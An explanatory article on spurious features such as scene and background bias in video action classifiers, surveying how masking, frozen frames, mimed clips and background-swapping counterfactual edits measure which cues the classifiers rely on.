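# Spurious features in video classifiers and how counterfactual editing exposes them

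## Spurious features and how a controlled edit tests for them

A video classifier is a computer model that takes a short clip and returns a label, such as the action a person performs, the emotion on a face, or whether the footage is real or fake. The model receives the clip as a series of still frames, each a grid of coloured pixels. It computes a score for each possible label and predicts the one with the highest score. Engineers train it on thousands of clips that people have labelled, adjusting its weights until the scores agree with the labels, and then measure its accuracy on clips they held back from training.

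This procedure doesn't specify which part of a clip should produce the score. A single frame contains scenery, clothing and equipment, which researchers call static cues, while motion only appears across several frames in order. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that has to recognise "put-down plate". A classifier could reach that label from the sight of the plate or from the downward movement, and its accuracy may not show which one it used. If it relies on the plate, it will fail when a hand covers the plate or a flat lid replaces it, and if it relies on the movement, it will fail when somebody lowers a different object.

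Training videos tend to show actions in typical scenes, such as skiing on snow and swimming in pools. Snow is a spurious feature for the label "skiing" because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label describes. Shortcut learning means learning to rely on such a feature because it is enough to score well on the training data. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) names the correlation between scenery and human movement as one cause of the problem. A classifier that uses scenery as a shortcut has background bias, which means it tends to name the action that fits the scene instead of the action the person performs. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) reports background bias in ordinary classifiers, in models trained to match images with text, and in language models that accept video, though the language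 models relied on the background less.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on the usual benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one example, an X-ray classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token in the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The paper attributes such rules partly to the training objective, which does little to make a network learn more once it has a simple predictor that works. In a skiing video, snow fills much of every frame, whereas a turn lasts a second or two and the camera may lose it, so a network would learn to use the snow sooner.

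### Why test accuracy misses the shortcut

Two hypothetical classifiers show the difficulty precisely. Let "snow" equal 1 if the clip contains snow, and let "turning motion" equal 1 if a person makes a skier's turns. Each is 0 otherwise. Each classifier labels a clip "skiing" if its score is positive.

- Snow-heavy classifier: score = 2 × snow + 1 × turning motion − 1.5
- Motion-heavy classifier: score = 1 × snow + 2 × turning motion − 1.5

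| Clip | Snow-heavy score | Motion-heavy score |
|---|---|---|
| Snow and turning motion | +1.5 (skiing) | +1.5 (skiing) |
| Neither | −1.5 (not skiing) | −1.5 (not skiing) |
| Turning motion, snow removed | −0.5 (not skiing) | +0.5 (skiing) |
| Snow, turning motion removed | +0.5 (skiing) | −0.5 (not skiing) |

If snow and turning motion always occur together in the collected videos, every training and test clip belongs to one of the top two rows, where both classifiers are perfect and give identical scores. Adding more test clips of the same kind would not help distinguish them. With the constant at −1.5, any two weights that add up to more than 1.5 classify these clips equally well, including 3 for snow and 0 for motion. The classifiers' scores differ only when one feature appears without the other.

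Geirhos and colleagues produced the same situation in a real network by training it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than chance, because it had learned location instead of shape. Pictures that differ from the training data in this way are called out-of-distribution.

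Real collections are rarely this clean, and some skiing clips will show a dry slope. Accuracy on those exceptions would in principle reveal the shortcut, but someone has to find and label them first, and there may be only a handful. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately kept the misleading correlation in the validation data, the held-back examples that engineers use to choose between versions of a model. They found that this choice was unreliable with so few exceptions in the data.

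### Measuring the effect of one feature

Researchers can make the clip they need instead of waiting to find it. An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value regardless of the other features. Applying an intervention to a video produces a counterfactual edit, a copy in which one chosen feature differs and everything else is meant to stay the same. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for still images and adds that the edited region must remain identifiable, so that there is still a correct answer to compare with.

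Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a quantity. For snow it reads:

effect of snow = E[ f(clip) | do(snow = 1) ] − E[ f(clip) | do(snow = 0) ]

Here f is the classifier's output, E is the average over many clips, and "do" means that the tester sets the feature rather than observing it. If every clip exists with and without the feature, the effect is the average difference within the pairs. For snow, this is 2 for the snow-heavy classifier and 1 for the motion-heavy one. Without the "do", the formula compares clips that contain snow with different clips that don't. In the collected videos that difference is 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3 for both classifiers, because the skiers' turns appear in exactly the clips that contain snow.

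The measured effect depends on which output the tester averages. If "skiing" counts as 1 and "not skiing" as 0, the effect of snow is 1 for the snow-heavy classifier and 0 for the motion-heavy one, although snow still changes the motion-heavy classifier's score by a full point. A study that counts only changed labels can therefore miss a dependence that would change the label of a clip whose score is closer to the threshold. Averaging can also hide a dependence. If removing a feature raises the score in half the clips and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the average effect is zero even though the score changes in every clip.

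A classifier may ignore a feature even when that feature correlates strongly with the label in the training data. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a set where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They then flipped only the colour of each test bar. The predictions stayed the same, so the effect of colour was zero. With enough training data, the network had learned to ignore colour. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that finds a concept's direction in the network's internal activity, gave colour a score of 1.0. The researchers think the correlation between colour and label probably distorted the score.

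Saliency maps have a different weakness. They highlight the pixels that contributed most to a prediction, but they don't show whether the classifier used appearance or motion. If a map highlights the skier's legs, the classifier may be responding to the ski trousers or to the turn. Vasu and colleagues designed their method to address this ambiguity. It learns one mask over pixels and another over frames, and it replaces each discarded frame with a copy of the nearest frame it keeps, which stops the motion but preserves the appearance.

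In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested how well people find shortcuts with explanations of this kind. They trained image classifiers to depend on a planted signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the dependence, they edited the signal into images that lacked it and measured how often the prediction changed to the class associated with the signal. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. Saliency methods could pick out the tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but did worse with the blur and sometimes highlighted a signal that the model did not use. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods tested helped people who had not been told what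 to look for. The comparison slightly favors the edit over the explanations, because the edit also required knowing the signal in advance.

### Available information and used information

An easier test than editing is to train a new classifier on part of the input, such as backgrounds with the people cut out. If it predicts the action well above chance, the backgrounds in the dataset contain information about the label, but the test doesn't show whether another classifier uses that information. In the skiing example, a classifier with the score 3 × snow − 1.5 is right every time without any input from the skier, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier an engineer is about to deploy is the snow-heavy or the motion-heavy one.

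*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) studies mostly language models and distinguishes the shortcuts in a dataset from the shortcuts a model uses. In one task, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models trained on the hypothesis alone do better than chance, so the data contain a shortcut. To find out whether a model trained on both sentences uses it, the researchers swapped the premise for one from an unrelated example. The right answer should then nearly always be "leaves it open", and a model that keeps its old answer has not used the premise. Across ten datasets, the models did not always use the shortcuts in the data. GPT-3 relied less on the full input as it received more worked examples, even though its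 test accuracy went up.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that a dataset may still contain a shortcut when a partial-input model does badly on it, because the shortcut may need both parts of the input. They added trivial patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model and solved 15% of the examples that others had regarded as hard.

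Elazar and colleagues swapped the premise instead of deleting it because a model trained on pairs of sentences has no training on single ones. If the premise were deleted, the model's answer may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Masking the snow in a video with a grey patch raises the same doubt, which is one argument for swapping the background behind a person instead of blacking it out.

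### Choosing the feature or choosing the prediction

So far the tester has picked a feature, changed it and watched the prediction. This measures how often changing that feature changes the prediction, with a margin of error, but it does not test features the tester did not think of.

The procedure also runs in the other direction, without the tester having to name a feature to edit. The tester picks a different prediction, and a search looks for a small, meaningful change to the video that makes the classifier give it. The result is a counterfactual explanation. For example, the tester might pick "not skiing" for a clip of a skier turning on snow. With the classifier that relies mostly on snow, removing the snow changes the prediction but removing the turns doesn't, so the search ends with a skier on bare ground. With the classifier that relies mostly on motion, it ends with somebody standing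 still in the snow.

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, set out requirements for a counterfactual video meant to explain a classifier. The classifier must give the requested label, and the change must be small, confined to what matters, and something a person could actually do. The video must also look like real footage, with smooth and physically plausible movement from frame to frame. They distinguish this kind of explanation from counterfactual generation, which makes alternative versions of data without trying to explain any model. They report that their search can identify spurious features in video classifiers.

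Delzer and Bender describe a classifier for smiling and non-smiling faces, trained on photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. A search for an edit that changes the classifier's output from "not smiling" to "smiling" can alter the mouth so that the person really smiles, which they call a true counterfactual. It can also leave the mouth alone and darken the watermark, which they call a false counterfactual because the person is still not smiling. The false counterfactual is good evidence about the classifier, and arguably the more useful of the two. Delzer and Bender also describe feedback accuracy, the share of true counterfactuals among all those the search produces. Measuring it requires a human expert or a model free of the bias to supply the correct label.

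The main risk of the search is finding an adversarial perturbation, a pixel change that is usually invisible to people and flips the prediction without changing anything meaningful. To avoid this, researchers usually run the search through a diffusion model, which generates images or video by removing noise step by step from a random start, because its output tends to look natural. Some also guide the search with a second, more robust classifier. Wang and colleagues object that the edit may then reflect the rules of the second classifier as well as those of the one under study. Even a faithful counterfactual explanation is only one example of a change that was enough to flip the prediction. Counterfactual edits can measure how often the classifier depends on a given feature, so it makes sense to use the search to find a candidate feature and then test it with edits across many clips.

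### What makes an edit sound

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive three requirements for image edits from the mathematics of causal models. An edit must produce the intended change (effectiveness). An edit that specifies no change must return the original image (composition). Where the process is invertible, changing a feature and then changing it back must return the original (reversibility). The distance between the original image and the returned one measures how far an editing tool falls short of composition and reversibility.

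Making the requested change is easier than leaving the rest of the image intact. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) reports results for 2,400 requests to insert or remove a medical finding in chest X-rays. The requested change appeared in 97.4% of cases, but only 93.5% also left other findings alone and passed the quality checks. About 4% of the edits therefore made the requested change but altered another finding or failed a quality check. If a classifier changed its prediction on 4% of such edits, it would be unclear whether the finding or the unintended changes were responsible.

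Editing tools differ considerably in how well they preserve features that an edit should leave unchanged. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) compared four generators on edits meant to change only the direction from which the X-ray beam passed through the chest. A separate classifier then predicted the patient's sex from each edited image. Its predictions matched the patient's record 95.3% of the time after edits by a diffusion model and 73.4% after edits by an older type of generator. The classifier makes some mistakes of its own, but the same one was used in both cases, which suggests that the difference comes from the edits.

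Unwanted changes can also be quite visible. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) shows an instruction to make a man "old" that also gave him glasses, while a different description of the original picture produced an old man without them. But a tester can hold too much fixed. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) warns that edits become unrealistic or misleading when they ignore features that depend on the edited one. For example, an edit that removes snow must also remove the ski tracks in it. "One feature" therefore has to include whatever necessarily follows from it, and careful researchers state which changes they counted as part of the feature.

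Realism matters because, as Delzer and Bender note, deep networks behave very unpredictably on out-of-distribution input. This requirement partly conflicts with the edit itself, since a skier without snow is unusual by design. The tester can still ask for each part of the video to look like genuine footage, even though the combination is new.

No editing tool is perfect, so the remaining damage needs measuring. That is the job of a control edit, which goes through the same processing but leaves the tested feature's meaning unchanged. For snow, the tester might replace the slope with a different snowy slope. Suppose that the motion-heavy classifier also loses one point whenever a clip shows traces of editing:

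- Original clip: 1 + 2 − 1.5 = +1.5
- Snow removed: 0 + 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5
- Snow replaced with other snow: 1 + 2 − 1.5 − 1 = +0.5

Removing the snow flips the label and lowers the score by two points. Without the control, a tester would attribute the whole drop to the snow. The control shows that editing alone lowers the score by one point, which leaves one point for the snow, its true weight. The subtraction is exact because this score is a plain sum. In a real network, the damage from editing and the feature may interact, and the control then gives an estimate. The control should also be as invasive as the edit, because a generator that has to change nothing may do much less damage than one that has to rebuild a mountainside.

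### When context counts as evidence

An edit can establish that a classifier uses snow, but whether snow is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its example is a classifier for land birds and water birds. The water behind the birds is spurious if the aim is to sort them by their bodies, but if the aim is to sort them by habitat, the water is what matters and the bird's body becomes the distraction. Geirhos and colleagues likewise write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

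The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. The link between skiing and snow is of the first kind. If a broadcaster's logo appears on all the skiing clips because they came from one channel, that correlation is an accident of sampling, and hardly any task would make the logo relevant. Whether snow is relevant depends more on the task. A classifier that relies on it may work well for someone searching a sports archive but would be useless to a coach who films on dry slopes.

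People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people respond faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but missing context impairs recognition much less in people than in networks. Requiring that snow have no effect on an action classifier therefore seems too strict. It is more sensible to require that the label stay the same when the snow is removed but the turns are still clearly visible. The motion-heavy classifier meets this requirement by half a point.

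## Early tests: recognising actions with the person or the motion removed

### Blacking out the person

The earliest of these tests used a crude edit. In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) blacked out the centre of every frame, where the person usually is, and ran an existing classifier on the rest. Their clips came from UCF101, a dataset of about 13,000 YouTube videos showing 101 actions, mainly sports and musical performances. The classifier scores colour frames and optical flow (a map of how far each point in the picture moves between frames) separately, then combines the two sets of scores.

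The classifier was 84.3% accurate on whole clips. With the centre blacked out, it was still 47.4% accurate, when guessing would give about 1%. He et al. also tried the reverse, keeping the centre and blacking out the surroundings, and got 56.9%. Accuracy on the surroundings alone was therefore only 9.5 points lower than on the part of the picture with the person in it. Most of the accuracy on the surroundings came from static cues, since the colour half of the classifier scored 45.3% on them by itself and the optical-flow half only 26.8%.

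The black area didn't follow the person, and in 1,114 of the 3,783 test clips it covered only part of the body, which would raise the score. But the classifier had been trained on whole frames, so the unfamiliar black patches would lower it. The centre also tends to contain the violin or the barbell, so the 56.9% doesn't measure recognition of the body alone. The experiment shows that surroundings can be enough to identify many of these actions, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the classifier relies on them when the person is visible.

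The finding held up in a more careful repeat three years later. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) used Kinetics-400, a dataset of short web videos labelled with 400 human actions. They tracked each person with a detector and painted the box around them grey. The accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary clips fell from 74.5% on ordinary clips to 38.7% on masked ones. A second classifier, trained only on masked clips, reached 63.9% on masked clips and 65.7% on ordinary ones. It was more accurate than the first classifier on some actions, such as "long jump" (72% against 62%).

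The masked clips contain enough information for about 64% accuracy, but the ordinary classifier reached only 38.7% on them. It may have learned less about backgrounds because it had people to learn from, or the grey boxes may have interfered with its predictions. We can't tell which from these numbers. Weinzaepfel and Rogez say the second classifier had no humans in its training data, which is probably a little too strong, because they report elsewhere in the paper that their detector misses people in many of the dataset's close-ups and first-person clips. A grey box that follows a runner also still shows how fast the runner moves.

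### Putting a number on a dataset's bias

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, proposed a measure of how far a dataset can be solved with the wrong kind of feature. They call it representation bias:

representation bias = log( accuracy with one kind of feature ÷ accuracy by chance )

Scene bias is the natural logarithm of the accuracy that scene features give divided by the accuracy of chance, so a bias of zero means that the features do no better than guessing. To measure it, Li and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, kept its weights fixed, and trained a linear classifier on its output to predict the action. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives the calculation for UCF101, where scene features give 59.7% accuracy and chance gives 1.0%, so the scene bias is log(59.7 ÷ 1.0) = 4.09.

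The table gives the scene bias that Li and colleagues report for five datasets. The last column gives the accuracy used to calculate each bias figure, worked out by reversing the formula.

| Dataset | Actions | Chance accuracy | Scene bias | Accuracy with scene features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 17% | 1.39 | about 68% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 2.0% | 2.92 | about 37% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 1.0% | 4.09 | about 60% |
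| Kinetics | 400 | 0.25% | 3.96 | about 13% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 2.1% | 1.26 | about 7% |

The bias score depends heavily on the number of actions in a dataset. KTH and Diving48 have similar scores, although a classifier using scene features labels two thirds of KTH clips correctly and hardly any from Diving48. The score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 1.79 for KTH and 5.99 for Kinetics. Comparisons are safest between datasets with similar numbers of actions, such as HMDB51 and Diving48, whose scores differ greatly.

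Calling these features "scene" features is also a little misleading, because the place-recognition network receives whole frames with the person still in them and may pick up clothing or posture too. That could be one reason the biases for objects, scenes and people were close to each other within each dataset.

### Diving48

Li and colleagues built Diving48 to keep this bias low. They chose competitive diving because nearly every clip shows a diving board, a pool, spectators and a diver in swimwear, so none of these identifies the dive. The sport's governing body defines each dive by its take-off, somersaults, twists and body position in flight. The dataset covers 48 such combinations, some of which differ in only one element, such as the number of somersaults. Paid online workers labelled the 18,404 clips by transcribing the information board that competition footage shows before each dive.

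The best classifier that Li and colleagues tried was C3D, a network that processes a block of consecutive frames together. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of frames, from 11.5% with 8 to only 27.6% with 64. They took this rise as a sign that the dataset requires a classifier to follow movement over time.

Later researchers kept the measure of bias but questioned this second conclusion. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) reports that accuracy on Diving48 had risen to as much as 80%, and warns that the backgrounds and viewpoints may contain unknown biases. One worry is that classifiers are never tested on dives at sites they haven't seen in training, because Li and colleagues deliberately spread the clips from each competition across the training and test sets.

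Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, tested directly whether networks need motion to recognise actions. They trained and tested networks on clips with the frames in random order, which preserves every image but destroys the motion. Accuracy held up fairly well on Diving48 and Kinetics but fell much further on Something-Something-v2, a dataset of hand actions in which "moving something from left to right" and its reverse are separate labels. The networks had trained on shuffled clips, so unfamiliarity with such clips can't explain the difference.

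Kowal and colleagues also estimated what share of a network's internal channels encodes motion. For one of their networks, the share was 23.1% after training on Diving48 and 28.2% after training on Something-Something-v2. The extended version of the paper, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), lowers the second figure to 23.6%. This leaves almost no difference between the two datasets, so the shuffling result is the stronger evidence.

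A plausible explanation is that a single frame can show whether a diver is tucked or bent at the hips. Body position is part of what the label means, so a classifier that uses it isn't relying on a spurious feature. But a classifier that can use body position may not have to learn motion, even after scene bias is removed from the dataset.

### Freezing the clip

If the surroundings are so informative, motion may add little. One way to check is to remove the motion and measure how much accuracy drops. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) did this with C3D by replacing each 16-frame clip with 16 copies of one frame chosen from it. Accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. Taken at face value, motion contributed about 25 points on UCF101 and 15 on Kinetics.

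Huang and colleagues argued that the edit did more than remove motion. C3D had been trained on moving clips, so a perfectly still one was out-of-distribution. The chosen frame might also be a bad one, such as an empty stretch of ice in a skating clip. They dealt with each problem separately, without changing C3D.

For the first problem, they trained a generator to turn a single frame into a full 16-frame clip, matching C3D's internal activity on that clip to its activity on the real one. The generator received no action labels, and at test time it had no information about how the person in the clip moved, so any motion it added was a guess. For the second problem, they ran C3D on clips generated from different frames and kept the clip that gave the most confident prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

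On UCF101, the generator alone cut the loss from 25 points to 9, and adding frame selection cut it to 6. On Kinetics, the two together cut it from 15 points to 5. The loss almost disappeared for around 40% of the actions in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics. Recognising "walking with dog" depended least on the clip's own motion, presumably because the dog is visible in any frame, while recognising push-ups still depended on it.

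Most of the original drop on UCF101 therefore occurred because frozen clips are unlike normal video. A control edit is meant to measure this kind of effect. The black rectangles used in 2016 and the grey boxes used in 2019 may have reduced the classifiers' performance in the same way.

Huang and colleagues present the 6 points as an upper limit on the effect of motion, but the generator puts motion back in. Given a still frame of somebody balancing on a surfboard, it can add roughly the right sway, and C3D may then depend on that sway. The experiment therefore shows that a clip's real motion adds little to what one good frame suggests, not that C3D ignores motion. Another of their results also needs caution. When they used the correct label to pick the best frame, accuracy on Kinetics was 11 points higher than on the original clips, but they could find nothing visibly special about the chosen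 frames. They suggest that this may be related to adversarial perturbations.

Later studies broadly support the earlier results. Kowal and colleagues found that most of the action classifiers they examined encode more static information than motion. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2021) used shuffled frames to show that temporal information is essential for telling some actions apart and redundant for others. This agrees with the split between push-ups and dog-walking.

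### Training a classifier to ignore the scene

In 2019, Choi and colleagues tried to remove the background bias from the classifier itself. They added two penalties, or losses, to the ordinary training on action labels.

The first is a scene adversarial loss. A small second network tries to name the scene from the features that the main network computes. The second network adjusts its weights to get better at this, while the main network adjusts its own to make the task harder. The main network therefore minimises

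action loss − 0.5 × scene loss

and it does best when its features identify the action but not the place. The training videos had no scene labels, so Choi and colleagues used the predictions of an existing place-recognition network.

The second is a human mask confusion loss, which uses the 2016 edit in training. A detector draws a box around each person in a clip, and the researchers fill the boxes with the frame's average colour. Training then pushes the main network to spread its prediction evenly over all the actions. The loss measures this with entropy, which is zero if the network puts all its probability on "swimming" and reaches its maximum, log 200 or about 5.3, if it gives each of 200 actions the same probability.

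A scene classifier using the network's features was correct 29.7% of the time when the network was trained without the two losses, and 2.9% of the time when it was trained with them. Chance is 0.3%. Choi and colleagues then took networks trained with and without the losses on 200 of the Kinetics actions and trained each further on other datasets. The first three rows below give accuracy in classifying the action. The last two give average precision, a score for locating actions within a video.

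| Dataset | Task | Without the losses | With the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | Name the action | 53.6 | 56.7 |
| UCF101 | Name the action | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Diving48 | Name the action | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| THUMOS-14 | Find when it happens | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| JHMDB | Find where it happens | 32.5 | 34.5 |

Every score improved, but modestly. On HMDB51, the scene adversarial loss accounted for most of the gain, reaching 56.2% by itself. The relative gain was largest on Diving48, which has the lowest scene bias, and smallest on UCF101, which has the highest. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.896 between scene bias and relative gain, as expected if the losses reduce reliance on scenery. But they calculated it from only seven points across three datasets, counting each of the three standard splits of HMDB51 and of UCF101 separately. A network could also satisfy the mask loss by becoming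 uncertain whenever it detects a flat-coloured box, while still relying on the background in ordinary clips.

*DEVIAS* (Bae, Ahn and colleagues, 2023), which Choi co-authored, still treats reliance on the scene as a problem, but argues that a network trained to discard the scene loses useful context. Its network instead learns separate features for the action and the scene. The paper also sorts real videos by whether their combination of action and scene occurred in training, such as walking a dog on grass, or did not, such as walking a dog in a snowfield. An ordinary classifier scored 82.5% on the familiar combinations and 34.9% on the new ones, though some of that gap may have other causes because the two groups contain different clips. The *DEVIAS* network reached 36.2% on the new combinations, which suggests that the problem was still largely unsolved on natural footage.

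### Mimed actions

Weinzaepfel and Rogez used videos of mimes to remove the scene and the equipment without editing any pixels. A mime playing an invisible violin makes a violinist's movements without a violin or a concert hall. The clip is a kind of counterfactual edit, but without the grey boxes or frozen frames that software editing can leave.

Such clips were hard to find. Weinzaepfel and Rogez searched YouTube in several languages for words such as "miming", "imaginary" and "invisible" together with an action or object, and watched hours of video to fill the gaps. A classifier had helped filter candidate clips for Kinetics, but this didn't work here because classifiers fail on mimes. The resulting dataset, also called Mimetics, has 713 clips covering 50 of the Kinetics actions. Weinzaepfel and Rogez made sure that a human could recognise each action, and they intend the dataset only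 for testing.

A standard classifier trained on Kinetics got 8.6% of the mimed actions right. It labelled a man pretending to play the piano on a cloth-covered table as "massage back", apparently because the table looked like a massage table. A classifier built on features from a body-pose detector got 14.2% of the mimed actions right, but on Kinetics it reached 32.8%, compared with 74.5% for the standard classifier.

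The fall from 74.5% to 8.6% overstates the effect of the missing context. Mimes exaggerate, so the movement changes too, and the standard classifier did worse on professional mime artists (4.9%) than on other people (9.8%). Many Kinetics labels are also very similar, such as those for eating different foods, and are hard to tell apart without the food. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained the pose-based classifier on only the 50 relevant actions, its score rose from 14.2% to 25.1%. The mimed clips also have no matching clips with the real objects, such as the same man playing a real piano.

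A comparison within Mimetics avoids some of these problems. Weinzaepfel and Rogez noted which clips still had a relevant object or scene, such as a real surfboard in a clip of someone practising indoors. Their totals imply that the standard classifier was right on about 26% of these 129 clips. It was right on 4.5% of the 584 clips with neither. For the pose-based classifier, the figures are about 22% and 12.7%. The two groups contain different mixes of actions, but the standard classifier's much steeper drop is hard to explain unless it depends more on objects and scenery.

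## Swapping the background behind the same person

Masking leaves unfamiliar patches in a video, and mimed clips have no matching originals. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022) addressed both problems in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* by cutting people out of videos and pasting them onto backgrounds from other videos. Their software, the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT), needs no new filming or labelling, so it can turn an existing test set into thousands of counterfactual edits.

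### How the toolkit edits a video

HAT first uses a segmentation network to mark the pixels in each frame that belong to a person. A second network then replaces those pixels with generated scenery, a step called inpainting. Finally, HAT pastes the person onto another video, from which it has removed the original person in the same way. For example, it can show a violinist from a concert hall playing on an empty ski slope.

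The first two steps also produce two simpler sets of videos. Background-only videos show the inpainted scene with nobody in it. Human-only videos keep the person and replace everything else with one flat colour. Chung and colleagues used the average colour of the whole dataset, because a single frame's average can reveal the scene, such as green for a sports field or blue for water.

There are four sets of swapped videos, which differ in where the new background comes from:

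- Same: a video of the same action.
- Random: a video of a different action, picked at random.
- Close: a video of one of the five actions with the most similar scenery.
- Far: a video of one of the 200 actions with the least similar scenery.

For each action, HAT runs a place-recognition network on the frames of that action's videos and averages the predictions. It treats two actions as having similar scenery if their averages are close.

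The researchers applied HAT to the Kinetics-400 validation set, which has 19,877 videos. For the swapped sets, they kept only videos in which people fill between 5% and 50% of every frame, so that the person and the background stay visible. That left 5,631 videos, or 28%. To compensate, they made three versions of each swap with different backgrounds.

### Four metrics

Two of HAT's metrics are ratios:

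background-only ratio = accuracy on background-only videos ÷ accuracy on original videos

human-only ratio = accuracy on human-only videos ÷ accuracy on original videos

The other two metrics apply to the swapped videos. Swap human accuracy is the share of videos for which the classifier predicts the person's action. Swap background error is the share for which it predicts the action from the video that supplied the background. For the violinist on the ski slope, "playing violin" counts towards the first and "skiing" towards the second. Any other label counts towards neither. A classifier that guessed at random among 400 labels would average 0.25% on each metric.

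### Results for 74 classifiers

Chung and colleagues tested 74 classifiers from a public library, covering 14 designs, all trained on Kinetics-400. On the randomly swapped videos, the classifiers predicted the person's action 16.8% of the time on average and the action associated with the background 29.5% of the time. All 74 predicted the background's action more often than the person's.

In the remaining 53.7% of cases, the classifiers gave a third label. Some of these labels probably reflect background bias too. For the violinist, neither metric would count "snowboarding", which plainly comes from the snow, or "playing cello", which comes from the bowing.

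The classifiers kept about 70% of their original accuracy when the person was removed, but only about 30% when the background was removed. Chung and colleagues conclude that the background influences the classifiers more than the person does, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because inpainted scenery looks fairly natural, whereas a cut-out figure on a flat colour is clearly out-of-distribution. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, which later used the same metrics, warns that the human-only ratio may be unsuitable for this reason.

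The two ratios are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to 100%, as 70% and 30% happen to. In the later paper, one network had a background-only ratio of 70.1% and a human-only ratio of 65.2% on a set of 13 actions, so for many of those videos either part must have been enough by itself.

### The same-class swap as a control edit

SlowFast-ResNet101, a classifier that processes each clip at two frame rates at once, was 78.1% accurate on the original videos.

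| New background | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | 69.6% | (the same label) |
| Close | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Random | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Far | 15.4% | 40.0% |

The random swap lowers the score by 59.9 points compared with the original videos. Besides changing the background, it leaves cut-out edges, patches of inpainting and a person whose lighting doesn't match. The same-class swap has these faults too, but its new background still fits the action, so it serves as the control. It lowers the score by 8.5 points, which leaves 51.4 points attributable to the mismatch between person and background.

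The 8.5-point difference is less certain than the 51.4-point one. The 78.1% comes from all 19,877 videos and the 69.6% from the 5,631 that passed the size filter, so the difference reflects both damage from editing and the change in videos. If the selected videos are easier because the person is clearly visible, the damage from editing is larger than 8.5 points. The random and same-class sets start from the same selection of people, so the filter can't explain the 51.4-point gap between them.

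SlowFast scored 69.6% when the new background came from the same class, but it could have classified many of those videos correctly from the background alone, since it was 56.1% accurate on background-only videos. The pasted person still had some influence. If SlowFast had ignored the person, it should have named the background's action in roughly 56% of the randomly swapped videos, but it did so in only 33.6%.

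The close set's backgrounds show similar kinds of place, so the pasted person should look less odd there. Even so, the classifier's accuracy on the person's action was 40 points lower than with a same-class background, and far backgrounds lowered it by only another 14 points. Most of the loss therefore occurs as soon as the background comes from a different action, even if the type of place hardly changes. This suggests that the classifier was using something more specific than a gym or a kitchen, most likely equipment.

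### Frames, sampling and accuracy

Chung and colleagues also compared design choices. TSN, a simple design without elaborate modelling of time, had a background-only ratio of 67.9% when trained with 8 frames per video, 68.3% with 5 and 69.4% with 3. For TSM, which exchanges information between neighbouring frames, the ratio was 67.5% when the frames were spread evenly over the video and 70.3% when they came from one short stretch. A classifier that sees less of a movement in training may well learn less about it. But these differences are all under 3 points, and other people had trained the classifiers, so other settings may have varied too.

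Accuracy on the original videos was a poor guide to background bias. A 152-layer CSN, another design, was slightly less accurate than SlowFast-ResNet101 on those videos (77.6% against 78.1%) but did better on both swap metrics. It predicted the person's action in 20.4% of the randomly swapped videos and the action associated with the background in 30.1%.

Extra training data improved recognition without reducing the bias. Pretraining one CSN network on a much larger video collection raised its ordinary accuracy from 78.1% to 83.2%. The network also became better at recognising both the person's action and the background in swapped videos, with swap human accuracy rising from 19.5% to about 25% and swap background error from 30.8% to 32.1%.

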